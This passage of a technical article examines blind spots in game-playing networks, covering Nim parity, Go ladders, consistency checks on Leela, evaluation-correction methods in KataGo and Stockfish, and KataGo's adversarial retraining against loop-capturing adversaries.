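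The 90 percent accuracy on five heaps is no better than always predicting a win for the player to move, who is lost in only 384 of the 3,840 possible positions. On the seven-heap board, that same prediction would be right about 94 percent of the time. The seven-heap network's values were close to zero at the start of the game, so its fault was a lack of information rather than the consistent bias towards one side seen with fortresses and loops.

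Self-play adds to the difficulty because a mistake later in a game can give an earlier position the wrong training label. Zhou and Riis report in *Exploring Parity Challenges in Reinforcement Learning through Curriculum Learning with Noisy Labels* (2023) that even a modest share of wrong labels can reduce a network's accuracy on parity to chance in their experiments.

Two control experiments support the explanation that parity is the main obstacle. Replacing the five-heap network with tables that store a separate entry for each position made the policy about twice as accurate, but improved the values little. The other experiment gave each player their own heaps, which removes parity from the game because each player should then take one counter at a time. The network learned this strategy within ten training rounds.

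### What four million visits did in Nim

Zhou and Riis then ran long searches on single positions. The table shows the share of visits that went to a winning move.

| Heaps | 64 visits | 1,024 visits | 65,536 visits | 4.2 million visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 5, 5, 9 | 1.56% | 0.09% | 0.0015% | 0.0002% |
| 1, 3, 3, 5, 4, 10 | 4.68% | 0.29% | 53.7% | 99.1% |
| 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, 13 | 1.56% | 1.07% | 1.61% | 0.65% |

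In the first position, the only winning move takes seven counters from the heap of 9. This leaves two heaps of 5, which cancel out, and heaps of 1, 2 and 3. The network gave 97.4 percent of the prior to taking eight counters, which loses, and at most 0.2 percent to the winning move. It correctly scored the position after its preferred move as bad, but the search still visited the winning move only once in the first 65,536 visits and about nine times in 4.2 million. That growth fits the square-root rule for moves with a low prior.

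Only 2,880 positions can arise from that board, so the search made more than a thousand visits per position. A tree search gains little from having so few positions if it stores each one again for every order of moves that leads to it. A program that recorded each position once could solve the game almost instantly.

Search succeeded in the second Nim position. The network again preferred losing moves, but with less confidence, and between 1,024 and 65,536 visits the search found that taking the whole heap of 10 wins. On the seven-heap board, the priors were nearly equal and the values were close to zero. The table row for this board tracks one of the three winning moves, which takes 11 counters from the heap of 13. After 4.2 million visits, the search had given this move a smaller share than the 2 percent or so it would have received if the visits had been divided equally among the 49 legal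 moves.

Parity also occurs in chess, where search usually handles it better. Zhou and Riis tested Leela on a chess position built to imitate Nim with heaps of 3 and 2. Leela gave a losing pawn move a prior of 50.4 percent, but its value estimate was higher for the winning move, and the search switched to that move after a few visits. Search does not always correct Leela's errors, even when a win is near. In a position from a game against Stockfish 12, Leela missed a forced mate in five moves after more than a million visits, although the first move of the mate had a prior of 16.5 percent.

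Zhou and Riis used a small network and don't claim to have proved that AlphaZero's method cannot master Nim. On small boards, a network can represent the rule for winning, so the difficulty lies in learning it. In *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026), a network whose weights were constructed rather than trained never loses from any of the 448 winning positions with three heaps of up to seven counters.

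Riis (2024), in *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games*, proved that a restricted type of shallow network cannot compute parity for inputs of unlimited length. The proof does not cover the networks used in the experiments. Riis also found that giving a network the previous position helps. If the heaps were 1, 2 and 3 and the opponent took one counter from the last, the network needs only to undo the change in the ones column by removing the heap of 1. With 20 heaps and a million training examples, a network given both positions learned to do this, while one given only the current position did poorly. The method works only if the previous position was balanced, so it can't evaluate an arbitrary position.

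### Ladders in Go

In a ladder in Go, the defender tries to save a group that has one liberty left. The defender adds a stone, which gives the group two liberties, but the attacker fills one and the defender has to extend again. This repeats diagonally across the board until the group reaches the edge, where the attacker captures it, unless another of the defender's stones lies in the path and lets the group escape.

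Beginners learn to read ladders early because neither player has much choice of moves. Yet *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) reports that ELF OpenGo, which also misjudges loops, often mishandled ladders. A single stone on the far side of the board can decide the outcome, so a network has to connect distant points correctly or rely on search.

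To read a ladder across most of a 19×19 board, the search has to follow one line for more than 50 plies. If 90 percent of the visits continue the ladder at each ply, about 0.5 percent are left after 50 plies, so a search of 1,000 visits reaches the end about five times. If only 80 percent continue, the search needs about 70,000 visits to reach the end once. Unlike a chain of neglected moves, a ladder can take many visits to finish even when the network prefers every move in it.

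Wu handled ladders in KataGo by having a hand-coded routine work them out and giving the results to the network as an input. The routine can follow a ladder to its end because each step has so few sensible moves. But this fix only covers ladders, and it depends on a programmer knowing what the network gets wrong. KataGo's network also receives liberty counts from a routine, yet it still misjudges loops of stones.

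### Equivalent chess positions with different scores

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr designed the tests in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* for positions whose true value nobody knows. If an engine gives different scores to two positions that must have the same value, at least one score is wrong. They ran four such checks on Leela with 400 visits:

- In positions without pawns or castling, rotating or reflecting the board should not change the score.
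- Swapping the two sides' pieces and the player to move should not change it either.
- When a player has only one legal move, the scores before and after it should agree.
- The scores before and after the engine's own recommended move should also agree, apart from small differences.

Large disagreements were rare. On the scale from −1 to 1, the score changed by more than 0.25 in 0.6 percent of the rotated or reflected positions, 0.2 percent of the recommended moves, 0.05 percent of the forced moves and 0.01 percent of the positions with sides swapped. Some were severe. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68 percent chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After Black played it, the estimate fell to zero because the move allowed White to force mate.

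The researchers repeated the recommended-move check with different amounts of search. The table shows the share of positions whose score changed by more than each threshold.

| Visits | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.9% | 11.2% | 3.2% |
| 100 | 31.5% | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| 400 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| 1,600 | 10.5% | 0.06% | under 0.01% |
| 3,200 | 6.5% | 0.03% | under 0.01% |

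Increasing the search eightfold, from 400 to 3,200 visits, reduced failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. The decline was almost a straight line on logarithmic scales, with no sign of a visit count at which failures suddenly disappear.

Random samples can also miss the worst cases. The researchers used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly altered and combined positions, to look for boards whose score from Leela at 1,600 visits changed most when rotated. The score changed by more than 0.5 in 0.2 to 0.5 percent of the positions the algorithm tried, compared with 0.05 percent of a random sample.

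Stockfish's scores were more consistent with its hand-written evaluator than with its neural one, mostly because the hand-written version searched more positions. At equal playing strength, it searched about 4.1 million positions, compared with about 81,000 for the neural version. Its score changed by more than 0.25 after the recommended move in 1.6 percent of cases, compared with 5.1 percent for the neural version. When the researchers limited the hand-written version to 81,000 positions as well, its rate rose to 4.4 percent. For rotated and reflected boards, the same limit raised its rate from 1.2 to 12.4 percent, far above the neural version's 3.6 percent.

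An engine's scores can be consistent but wrong. For example, an engine that scores a drawn fortress at +6 before and after each quiet move passes the recommended-move check every time. These checks detect errors that differ between related positions, and search corrects those errors most easily. The checks therefore probably make search look more effective against blind spots than it is.

### Which errors search removed

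The tests with Leela allow a rough comparison of how much a fourfold increase in search helps.

| Test | Error rate at 400 visits | Error rate at 1,600 visits | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-piece endings, strong network | 0.0035% | 0.0004% | 8-fold |
| Five-piece ending, strong network | 0.086% | 0.028% | 3-fold |
| Score change above 0.25 after recommended move | 0.2% | 0.06% | 3-fold |
| Four-piece endings, weak network | 0.83% | 0.39% | 2-fold |
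| Score change above 0.05 after recommended move | 19.5% | 10.5% | 2-fold |

The tests measure different things, but search helped least where errors were already most common. In the chess endings, it removed nearly all the mistakes that a nearby mate, capture or promotion would expose. It also corrected mistakes in longer lines once it reached positions that the network scored correctly, as in the pawn race.

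Errors persisted longest in positions where the network misjudged most of what followed the right move, such as the five-piece ending that needed more than 80,000 visits. Search also failed to correct errors where the result depended on an exact sum that the network could not estimate. In some of the Go endgames, 100,000 visits or more did not produce a reliable choice, and on the seven-heap Nim board four million visits did not identify a winning move.

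## Using search results to correct the evaluator during play

When a search finds that the evaluator has scored a position wrongly, the backup corrects only the values above that position in the tree. If the same error occurs in another branch, the search has to find it again. Some programs avoid part of this repeated work by recording the difference between the evaluator's score and the searched score, then adjusting the evaluator's scores for similar positions without changing the network's weights. KataGo does this within a Go search, and Stockfish and several other chess engines do it throughout a game.

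### KataGo's subtree value bias correction

KataGo's developers found their method for correcting the evaluator during play in late 2020. KataGo's documentation illustrates it with a sequence of moves that the network keeps judging promising, although deeper search finds it bad in one branch after another.

1. KataGo groups the positions in the search tree by the player who made the last move, the location of the last two moves, and the pattern of stones in the five-by-five area around the last move, including which of those stones have one liberty left. If the ko rule forbids a recapture, the forbidden point is part of the description too.
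2. For each position n with visits below it, KataGo computes error(n) = v(n) − w(n), where v(n) is the network's value and w(n) is the average value of the visits below n.
3. It averages the errors in each group. A position with m visits below it gets the weight m^0.8, so ten times as many visits count about 6.3 times as much.
4. It subtracts 0.35 times the group's average error from the network's value for each position in the group.

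Suppose the network valued one position at 0.60, but 100 visits below it averaged 0.20, an error of 0.40. Another position in the same group has an error of 0.10 from 10 visits. The weights are 39.8 and 6.3, so the weighted average error is 0.36. If the search reaches a new position in this group and the network values it at 0.50, KataGo enters it in the tree as 0.50 − 0.35 × 0.36, or about 0.37.

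KataGo updates the averages after every visit, but it applies a group's latest correction to a position only when the search passes through that position. A reply that the search tried once and dropped therefore keeps its old value until the search returns to it. The priors don't change, so the search can still take a long time to first visit a refutation with a very low prior.

Older Go programs also shared information between branches. One method, RAVE, shared a move's value across a whole subtree, but this stopped being useful once networks could evaluate the entire board. KataGo's documentation suggests that errors are safer to share than values. For example, after a failed attack in one corner, a player may be winning in one branch and losing in another because the rest of the board differs, while the network overrates the attack by a similar amount in both.

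KataGo's documentation puts the gain from this method at 30 to 60 Elo. The release notes for version 1.8.0, which introduced the method, give 20 to 50 Elo for searches of several thousand visits.

### Correction history in chess engines

The equivalent in chess is called correction history. In the forum thread *@Discord guys*, Chaly (2024) credits the idea to the developer of the engine Caissa and describes the version that Chaly wrote for Stockfish. Stockfish keeps a table with entries for pawn structures, the arrangements of all the pawns on the board. Each entry records how far, and in which direction, search results have differed from the evaluator's scores in positions with that structure. There are too many structures for each to have its own entry, so the engine picks an entry using a few bits of a number computed from the pawns, and unrelated structures sometimes share an entry.

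Pawns suit this purpose because they move rarely. A search can examine millions of positions with the same pawn structure, and the evaluator plausibly makes similar errors in many of them.

Later versions added tables for other features. Xu (2024), in *Dev Builds » 20240917-1901*, adopted three from the engine Sirius, for the major pieces (queens and rooks), the minor pieces (knights and bishops), and everything except pawns. Tutkun (2024), in *Dev Builds » 20241012-1430*, added a table for the last two moves. Novák (2025), in *Dev Builds » 20250126-2141*, removed the table for major pieces.

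After searching a position, Stockfish compares the result with the evaluator's score, including any correction already applied. It skips the update if the side to move is in check or if the best move is a capture. Alpha-beta often returns only a bound on the true value, and then Stockfish updates the tables only if the bound is enough to show which way the evaluator was wrong. The size of the update, as given in Stockfish's 2025 source code, is

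b = (search result − evaluator's score) · depth / 8

with a limit of 256 in either direction. Deeper searches thus count for more. Each table multiplies b by its own constant and then changes its entry by a rule that appears in Stockfish's 2026 source code:

new entry = old entry + b − old entry · |b| / 1,024

The last term makes older evidence fade and keeps every entry between −1,024 and 1,024. When Stockfish next evaluates a position, it multiplies each matching entry by a weight between 0.05 and 0.07 and adds the sum to the evaluator's score.

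### One update and its effect on a sibling

Suppose White is to move, the evaluator returns +200 in internal units (Stockfish displays roughly 356 units as +1), and all the relevant entries are zero. A search to depth 8 returns +120 with a quiet best move, so b is −80. With the constants from the 2025 code, the pawn entry becomes −69, the minor-piece entry −91, the entries for White's and Black's pieces −101 each, and the entry for the last two moves −89.

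The table shows what happens to the next positions that the evaluator scores at +200, if White is again to move.

| Position | Matching entries | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|
| The same position | All five | +173 |
| A sibling with a black rook on another square | Pawns, minor pieces, White's pieces | +184 |
| A position that has only the pawns in common | Pawns | +196 |

The sibling's score has moved a fifth of the way to +120 before the sibling itself has been searched. If another search of the original position returns +120, the gap is now 53 instead of 80, so the next update is smaller. If the gap persists, further updates move the entries in the same direction until they reach their limit.

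Stockfish also treats a large correction as a sign that the evaluator is unreliable. It then prunes more cautiously and reduces the depth of late moves by less. At the largest possible correction, the reduction is about 1.3 plies smaller.

### How much strength the tables add

The gains in chess have been small. According to Next Chess Move's *Introduce static evaluation correction history*, Stockfish's first version of correction history could shift a score by at most 32 units, less than a tenth of a pawn. It won 32,757 and lost 32,299 of 128,672 short games against the version without it, a gain of about 1.2 Elo, and gained about 1.6 Elo in longer games. The table for the last two moves added about 0.8 and 1.6 Elo in similar tests. These figures are probably slightly too high, because a test stops once the results are convincing enough.

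A change to Stockfish in December 2025 gives a better idea of how much sharing corrections helps. Stockfish can search the same position on many threads, and until then each thread kept its own correction tables. anematode (2025), in *Dev Builds » 20251223-2042*, made the threads share these tables, so that one thread can use corrections that another has found. The Elo gains below are calculated from the reported wins and losses.

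| Threads | Time per player | Games | Gain in Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 s + 0.05 s per move | 58,536 | 2.2 |
| 8 | 20 s + 0.2 s per move | 27,716 | 3.6 |
| 64 | 10 s + 0.1 s per move | 16,918 | 5.3 |
| 64 | 60 s + 0.6 s per move | 15,504 | 4.9 |
| 256 | 5 s + 0.05 s per move | 7,124 | 11.3 |

Both sides used the same evaluator, and the gain grew with the number of threads that could use each other's results. Some of the gain may have another cause, since anematode expected a shared table to mix up unrelated structures less often.

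### Errors that no searched line exposes

Both methods assume that the search result is closer to the truth than the evaluator's score. Suppose the evaluator overrates a whole class of positions by b, and every line the search relies on ends inside that class. Let x be the correct score of the position, and x′ the score that the search would return if the evaluator were right everywhere. The gap is then

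(x + b) − (x′ + b) = x − x′

The shared error b cancels out, and in a fortress x and x′ are both zero, so the gap is zero and the tables record nothing. Given Rybka's nearly constant scores in the Petrosian–Hazai fortress, a correction table would have recorded almost no error. In Guid and Bratko's test, the same flat scores are a sign that the evaluator may be wrong.

A blind spot can make the correction harmful. Suppose the evaluator correctly scores a position at +1, and the search finds a quiet line into a drawn fortress that the evaluator scores at +6. The program records that the evaluator's score was 5 pawns too low and raises the scores of similar positions outside the fortress. Stockfish's rule of skipping captures prevents this only when the next move is a capture.

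Search alone can correct the score only if the player whom the evaluator underrates can force an exit from the class within the horizon. Correction during play requires this only at some position in the tree. If the search proves a draw for one position in a fortress, that result can lower the scores of thousands of positions with the same pawns whose own draws are still beyond the horizon. Quiet moves leave the pawns where they are, so a table keyed by pawn structure fits a fortress well.

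Even then, the size of the correction is limited. In the 2025 code, all five entries at their maximum change a score by 312 units, or about 0.9 pawns, so a false +6 would still be about +5.1. KataGo's correction has no such cap, but it removes only 35 percent of the average error. If the network gives a doomed loop a 99 percent chance of winning and every search in the group returns the true figure of 1 percent, the corrected estimate is still about 65 percent. That may be enough to change the move if another move scores 70 percent, but the program would still evaluate its position as favorable.

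KataGo's grouping also works poorly for loops. Whether stones form a closed loop depends on stones far outside a five-by-five area, so a position with a complete loop and one with a broken loop can fall into the same group and receive the same correction. Passes cause a similar problem. According to the notes for KataGo version 1.16.4, from October 2025, the correction no longer applies after a pass because there is no local pattern to tell such positions apart.

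The engine Seer instead groups positions by a key derived from the network's internal representation of them, as its programmer, Connor McMonigle, explained in the same thread as Chaly. A correction made for one fortress could then apply to another with different pawns. But the network may confuse a fortress with a winning position because it represents them in much the same way, and in that case the correction would also apply to the winning position.

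A user can also supply the missing line by hand, but has to know or guess where to look. KataGo 1.16.4 has an experimental option for interactive analysis, off by default. With it on, if the user plays forward along a line until KataGo finds a good move it had missed, and then steps back, the search of the earlier position is much more likely to find that move too. Martan did something similar with Stockfish in the April 2025 fortress.

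### The 50-move count as a source of evidence

Stockfish shrinks the evaluator's score as the 50-move count rises, which may produce a gap between the search score and the evaluator's score even when the search finds no way out of a fortress. Nicolet (2021) introduced this rule in *Dev Builds » 20210130-1220* so that Stockfish would consider pawn breaks sooner instead of shuffling its pieces in a blocked position. In the earlier example, the evaluator scores a fortress at +6 when the count is zero, and a 30-ply search returns +5.1. The correction tables would record this difference as an error of 0.9 pawns.

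Updates from such a search would hit the limit of 256, and about ten of them would bring the pawn entry to 91 percent of its maximum. The correction lowers the scores at both ends of the line equally, so the gap stays open and the entries keep changing. By this reasoning, correction history would lower the score of a fortress by up to about 0.9 pawns more than the shrinking does. It would do the same to a slow but genuine win, because the evidence comes from the count, not from anything the search found in the position.

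### Results on fortresses and loops

Nobody appears to have published a test of either method on the positions most relevant here. The Stockfish 18 announcement (2026) credits correction history and other refinements with making the engine significantly better at evaluating fortresses, but gives no figures. Version 18 also has a new network architecture, with inputs that mark threatened pieces, so comparing it with version 17 would not isolate the effect of correction history. A better test would be to run version 18 on the Penrose set with and without correction history.

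Stockfish had used correction history for about a year when forum members tested version 17.1 on Leela's queen sacrifice. At depth 35, it still scored the fortress at +3.12, which is consistent with the small size of the adjustment. Without a run with correction history disabled, we can't tell whether it lowered the score at all.

For Go, the reported gains of 20 to 60 Elo come from ordinary play, where large loops almost never occur, so they do not show how KataGo's correction affects loops. The deciding positions that Pelrine selected would be a suitable test. If the correction helps KataGo use a capture it found in one order of moves when it searches another, KataGo should need fewer visits to solve these positions with the correction than without it.

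## Retraining on the misjudged positions

Correcting scores during a game leaves the network's weights unchanged, so the next game starts with the same blind spot. Retraining changes the weights. For KataGo, that means changing which positions appear in its training games.

### The self-play loop

In the interview that Go Magic published, Wu describes KataGo's training as a feedback loop:

1. KataGo plays games against itself and searches before each move.
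2. The search chooses better moves than the network would alone, so the games show how a stronger player handles each position.
3. Training adjusts the network's priors towards the search's visit counts and its value towards the result of the game.
4. The improved network makes the search stronger, and the next games start from there.

Wu says that the part of the network that predicts the winner learns more slowly than the policy, and from noisier data, because a game gives feedback on many moves but has only one result. KataGo compensates by playing many of its moves after a small search, which yields more finished games for the same computing power. According to the appendices to *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, KataGo's current training run began with 1,500 visits for the moves that train the policy and 250 for the others, and these rose to 2,000 and 350 in March 2023.

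### Why self-play left the error in place

Self-play can remove an error only if the training data differ from the network's output, either because the search selects other moves or because the game ends differently from what the network predicted. This seldom happened with loop-shaped groups, because large loops are rare and the search that chooses the moves relies on the network's own scores. A full training search is about as large as the 1,600-visit searches that failed in Pelrine's ten deciding positions. In positions like those, the search selects a losing move, and the policy is trained to imitate it.

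The rules determine the result of a game, but the result reveals the danger to a loop only if the opponent captures it, and an opponent with the same blind spot seldom tries. Suppose that 100 training games contain a loop that correct play would capture, and that the opponent captures it in 20 of them. The network then learns that such a loop survives 80 percent of the time, when its true chance is zero, and more games of the same kind would not correct the error.

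### The positions added since December 2022

In December 2022, Wu set 0.08 percent of KataGo's self-play games to start from hand-written positions based on the adversary's attack. After Go players online found other kinds of loop, the training included those positions too, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent. The rest of each game is ordinary self-play.

Starting training games from the misjudged positions makes loops more common in the training data, and some of the games start close enough to the capture for a normal search to find it. Those games end with the right result, so the network can learn from them to score the last few positions before the capture. A search that starts a few moves earlier can then use those scores. In principle, the correction spreads to earlier positions as training continues.

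Even a small share of games that start from loops can supply many training samples. KataGo added about 870 million samples between the last network before the change and the December 2023 network. If games that start from loops supply as many samples each as other games, a 0.08 percent share of games would supply about 700,000 of those samples, and a 0.3 percent share about 2.6 million.

KataGo's training had already used the same method for other rare positions, and about 14 percent of its self-play games start from specially chosen ones. Some come from the Flying Dagger, a difficult opening sequence that early versions of KataGo misplayed. Tseng and colleagues trained their transformer program without these positions. In a game against the professional Ryan Li, the program misplayed the Flying Dagger, fell far behind and lost. It won the second game, in which Li agreed to avoid the sequence.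 The program had also trained far less than KataGo, so the missing positions may not be the only reason it misplayed the sequence.

### New adversaries against the retrained networks

The retraining worked against the original attack. *Early adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, reports that KataGo's May 2023 network, playing without search, won 94.1 percent of 2,000 games against the original adversary. Before the retraining, even ten million visits per move had not stopped the attack.

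The researchers then trained the adversary further against the new network, and later did the same with two later networks. The table shows how often each new adversary beat the network it had trained against.

| KataGo network | Adversary's wins at 4,096 visits | Adversary's wins in longer searches |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 visits |
| December 2023 | 65% | 27% at 65,536 visits |
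| May 2024 | 75% | 56% at 65,536 visits |

All three adversaries still attacked loops. The first moved the loop from the corner to the middle of one side. Its 17.5 percent win rate comes from 7 wins in 40 games, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 33 percent.

The second adversary started from the first and trained for another 1,098 GPU-days (days of work for one V100 graphics processor). It built nearly the same shape inside the loop in every game. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the adversary had to specialise because retraining had left fewer weaknesses to attack.

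In February 2024, Wu added positions from the second adversary and from the one that used the gift attack to KataGo's training. By May, the second adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65 to 3 percent, and the gift adversary's win rate at 512 visits had fallen from 91 percent to zero. The third adversary, which forms larger, oblong loops, also started from the first. It beat the May 2024 network after 293 more GPU-days of training, less than 1 percent of the computing power used to train that network.

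The adversaries differed as well as the networks, so the rising win rates don't show that KataGo was getting worse. Against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, the third adversary won 35 percent of its games, while the adversary trained for that network won 27 percent. The third adversary's win rate was still rising when the researchers stopped its training, so with more training it could have won more than 56 percent of its games.

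Pelrine tried to reproduce both later attacks by hand against the December 2023 network. The second adversary's attack took more than 20 attempts at 512 visits. The third adversary's larger loop worked on the third attempt, at 4,096 visits. The main difficulty with the third attack was making the enclosed group big without letting KataGo invade it or connect the loop to its other stones.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

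If each retraining leaves room for another attack, a defender could repeat the process until no attacks remain. Tseng and colleagues tried this for nine rounds, starting from the 2022 network and the original adversary. In each round, KataGo played 18 percent of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself. Unlike a copy of KataGo, the adversary has learned to capture the loop, so the danger appears much more often in these games than in self-play. The adversary then trained against the improved network before the next round.

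Over the nine rounds, training KataGo to defend against known attacks took 282 GPU-days, compared with 5,114 for training the adversary. At 256 visits, each new network soon won more than 95 percent of its games against the adversary it was training on, and it kept beating earlier adversaries.

The ninth adversary then trained against the ninth network, which was not retrained in response. The adversary won 59 percent of its games when the network used 4,096 visits and 42 percent when it used 65,536, although it had trained against no more than 512. It still attacked loops. Over the rounds, the adversaries had mainly varied the size and position of the loop and the group inside it. The inside group was very large in the second round, involved ko fights in the seventh and eighth, and was a small diamond of stones by the end. These variations hardly change the difficulty for a human, who can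 usually save the loop by capturing the group inside it first.

The ninth adversary also beat KataGo's own December 2023 network, which it had never trained against, in 66 percent of games at 256 visits and 36 percent at 4,096. Two separate retraining efforts had therefore left some of the same errors uncorrected.

Tseng and colleagues also trained two adversaries against only the final network. One started from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet learned to use loops. It still learned to use them, and won 81 percent of its games at 512 visits but only 4 percent at 4,096. The other, which passes on its first few moves, won 91 percent at 512 visits and 5 percent at 4,096.

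The first of these attacks depends on a shape called a bamboo joint, in which two pairs of stones face each other across a gap. The opponent can't normally cut them, because if it plays on one point in the gap, the owner connects at the other. The adversary leads KataGo to build a loop with several of these joints and then threatens to cut one. KataGo connects, which leaves the loop with one liberty, and the adversary captures the whole loop on the next move. Because the capture comes right after the mistake, a search of a few thousand visits will usually find it, which probably explains the sharp fall in the adversary's win rate.

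The defence weakened the network in ordinary play. With both sides at 4,096 visits, the 2022 network won 66 percent of its games against the network that had gone through nine rounds of retraining. The retrained network was still far stronger than any human.

Finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them, so Tseng and colleagues recommend looking for ways to generate attacks that need less computing power. They also suggest training against a varied population of opponents, which might discover weaknesses like the loop without a separate adversary.

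### What search adds after retraining

Before these results were known, a contributor to the forum thread *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo* argued that a retrained network needs to learn only a roughly correct concept of loops, and search can then "fill in all the gaps and cracks". The contributor also wondered whether Go programs would instead behave like image classifiers, which can be trained on one set of misleading patterns and still be fooled by slightly different ones.

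The nine rounds support the first idea for attacks the network has trained on. By the end of the last round, the network was winning 74 percent of its games at 8 visits and about 97 percent at 300 visits against the adversary it was training on.

The results are different for new attacks. The next table shows how many Elo points KataGo gained against each adversary when its visits doubled, calculated from the win rates. For comparison, Wang and colleagues' estimate for an older KataGo network in ordinary play comes to almost 150 points per doubling.

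| Network and adversary | KataGo's visits | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 network, original adversary | 4,096 to 10 million | 41 |
| May 2023 network, first new adversary | 4,096 to 100,000 | 54 |
| December 2023 network, second new adversary | 4,096 to 65,536 | 70 |
| May 2024 network, third new adversary | 4,096 to 65,536 | 37 |
| Nine-round network, ninth adversary | 4,096 to 65,536 | 30 |
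| Nine-round network, bamboo-joint adversary | 512 to 4,096 | 268 |
| Nine-round network, passing adversary | 512 to 4,096 | 304 |

These figures are rough, especially for May 2023, where so few games were played that the gain could be anywhere from about 20 to 90 points. Gains from search also tend to shrink at high visit counts, so the comparison with ordinary play is less exact. But the table doesn't suggest that retraining made search consistently more effective against the strongest attacks, since the unretrained network's gain of 41 points lies within the range of gains for the retrained ones.

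Retraining mostly changed how well KataGo did at a given number of visits. The May 2024 network lost 56 percent of its games at 65,536 visits, while the 2022 network lost 72 percent with about 150 times as many visits. An unknown part of that difference is due to the third adversary's unfinished training.

Against an attack whose positions are already in the training data, retraining helps far more than deeper search. The second adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65 to 3 percent, a drop of about 710 Elo points. At 70 points per doubling of visits, the December 2023 network would have needed roughly a thousand times as many visits to improve as much.

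By the same arithmetic, the May 2024 network would need about two billion visits per move to bring the third adversary down to 5 percent. This extrapolates far beyond the measurements, but it shows why search can't be relied on to correct every blind spot that retraining leaves. Search works when the capture soon follows the mistake. Attacks survive both remedies when the network still misjudges the loop and the search doesn't find the danger in time.

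The kind of attack an adversary finds may depend on where its training starts. Most of the adversaries that still worked at high visit counts were trained from earlier ones that already beat KataGo when it searched heavily. The bamboo-joint and gift adversaries started from an early version that didn't. The passing adversary is an exception because it started from the finished original adversary but failed at 4,096 visits. Its failure doesn't prove that the network is safe, because the ninth adversary beat the same network at 65,536 visits.

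### Changing the network instead

A network that generalises better might need fewer added positions, but Tseng and colleagues' transformer program doesn't appear to be one. Its training included no added loop positions, and at 65,536 visits it lost 78 percent of its games to an adversary that had trained against it for 409 GPU-days.

More search corrected the transformer program's score in the team's hand-built 11×11 position. Black is winning there, but at 512 visits the program gave White an average winning chance of 79.9 percent. At 2,048 visits, that fell to 6.5 percent. When the team broke the loop by swapping one stone, the estimate was 1.7 percent at just 512 visits.

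Ju and colleagues' hybrid network, ResTNet, gave more encouraging results. It begins with one convolutional block, followed by three groups, each with two convolutional blocks and one transformer block. In tests of smaller networks on 9×9 boards, a similar alternating design won 60.8 percent of its games against a set of KataGo networks, compared with 54.6 percent for a purely convolutional network and 39.9 percent for a pure transformer.

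ResTNet lost to the original adversary less often than a convolutional network did in a test of 720 games, 30 from each of 24 openings. Neither network had loops deliberately added to its training, so the difference comes from the architecture.

Ju and colleagues also tested what the two networks had learned about ladders. They froze each network and trained only a small additional output to predict whether the defender would escape, which works only if the network already contains the necessary information. The predictions were correct for 80 percent of ladders with ResTNet and 59 percent with the convolutional network. ResTNet therefore seems better at relating distant stones to each other, which may also help it with loops. Nobody appears to have trained ResTNet on added loop positions, so it isn't clear whether combining the two remedies would work better than either alone.

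### Training on a single problem

Retraining can be far more concentrated than it was for loops. The extreme case is problem 120 of *Igo Hatsuyōron*, a Japanese collection from 1713. Many players consider it the hardest Go problem ever composed. It fills the whole board and contains a chain of more than a dozen stones with only one liberty. The opponent would normally capture such a chain, but here capturing it at the wrong moment loses a larger race. The shape is so rare that programs trained on ordinary games badly misjudge it.

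Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* describes how Wu trained KataGo on this problem for a week with 28 graphics processors. About 70 percent of the self-play games started from positions in the problem, and the rest were ordinary games that preserved the network's general skill. One sixth of the problem games began from the initial position, and the others from positions in published human analysis and in KataGo's own preferred lines. Wu gave KataGo no information about which moves people thought best. He set the points compensation in each game to the value KataGo then estimated to be fair, so that a single point could decide the result.

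KataGo found most of the surprising moves that human analysts knew, including one that it rediscovered only in the last few days. It also proposed three new moves in the main line. The best human analysis had Black winning by three points, but KataGo's evaluation now had White winning by one or two.

Some errors remained even after this much training on one problem. In a few lines, KataGo's estimates were far from the ones it gave after playing the line out, and in some it needed at least tens of thousands of visits to settle on what seemed to be the right moves. Retraining had made it possible to find these moves with a feasible amount of search, but KataGo still needed that search.

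A volunteer then continued the work for eleven months on two graphics cards. According to Friday9i's *KataGo @ Igo Hatsuyoron 120*, the problem expert Thomas Redecker examined each new version of KataGo, looked for positions it misjudged and sent them back as starting positions for more self-play. Once KataGo had learned these, Redecker found new weaknesses. Redecker's role resembled the adversary's in the nine rounds, except that all the attacks concerned one problem. The resulting main line has 205 moves and ends with White one point ahead, though nobody has proved it correct.

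### Training for the 9×9 board

Wu also retrained KataGo for 9×9 boards, where ordinary KataGo networks kept changing their evaluations and refuting their own lines. According to KataGo's *Finetuned 9x9 Neural Net*, the training took several months on three graphics processors and used games starting from a wide range of 9×9 positions. Wu says in the interview that these included many positions KataGo had been misjudging.

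The specialised network was much better, and Wu used it to build a database of 9×9 openings. But Wu notes that many side lines still have winning chances of around 70 percent, whereas in a solved game every position would be a certain win, loss or draw. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) reports that the database has since grown by about 70 percent. Most of the lines rated as drawn remained stable, and the evaluations of most inferior moves shifted closer to 0 or 100 percent, but those of some variations swung much further.

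Some evaluations remain unsettled even on a board with 81 points, with a network trained only for that board and a much larger search. The remaining errors aren't necessarily blind spots, because the reports don't cover whether they follow a common pattern.

### KataGo's current networks

In the interview with Go Magic, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong. But Wu considers the underlying problem unsolved, because an unusual combination of features can still defeat the network. The interview is undated, but the host places the research on the attack "a year or two ago", which suggests the interview took place in 2024 or later.

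Both parts of that assessment fit the tests of the May 2024 network. The earlier attacks almost never worked against it, but a new one did. The features of a loop can combine in so many ways that it is difficult to cover them all by hand. Ten features with three possibilities each, for example, would allow 59,049 kinds of position.

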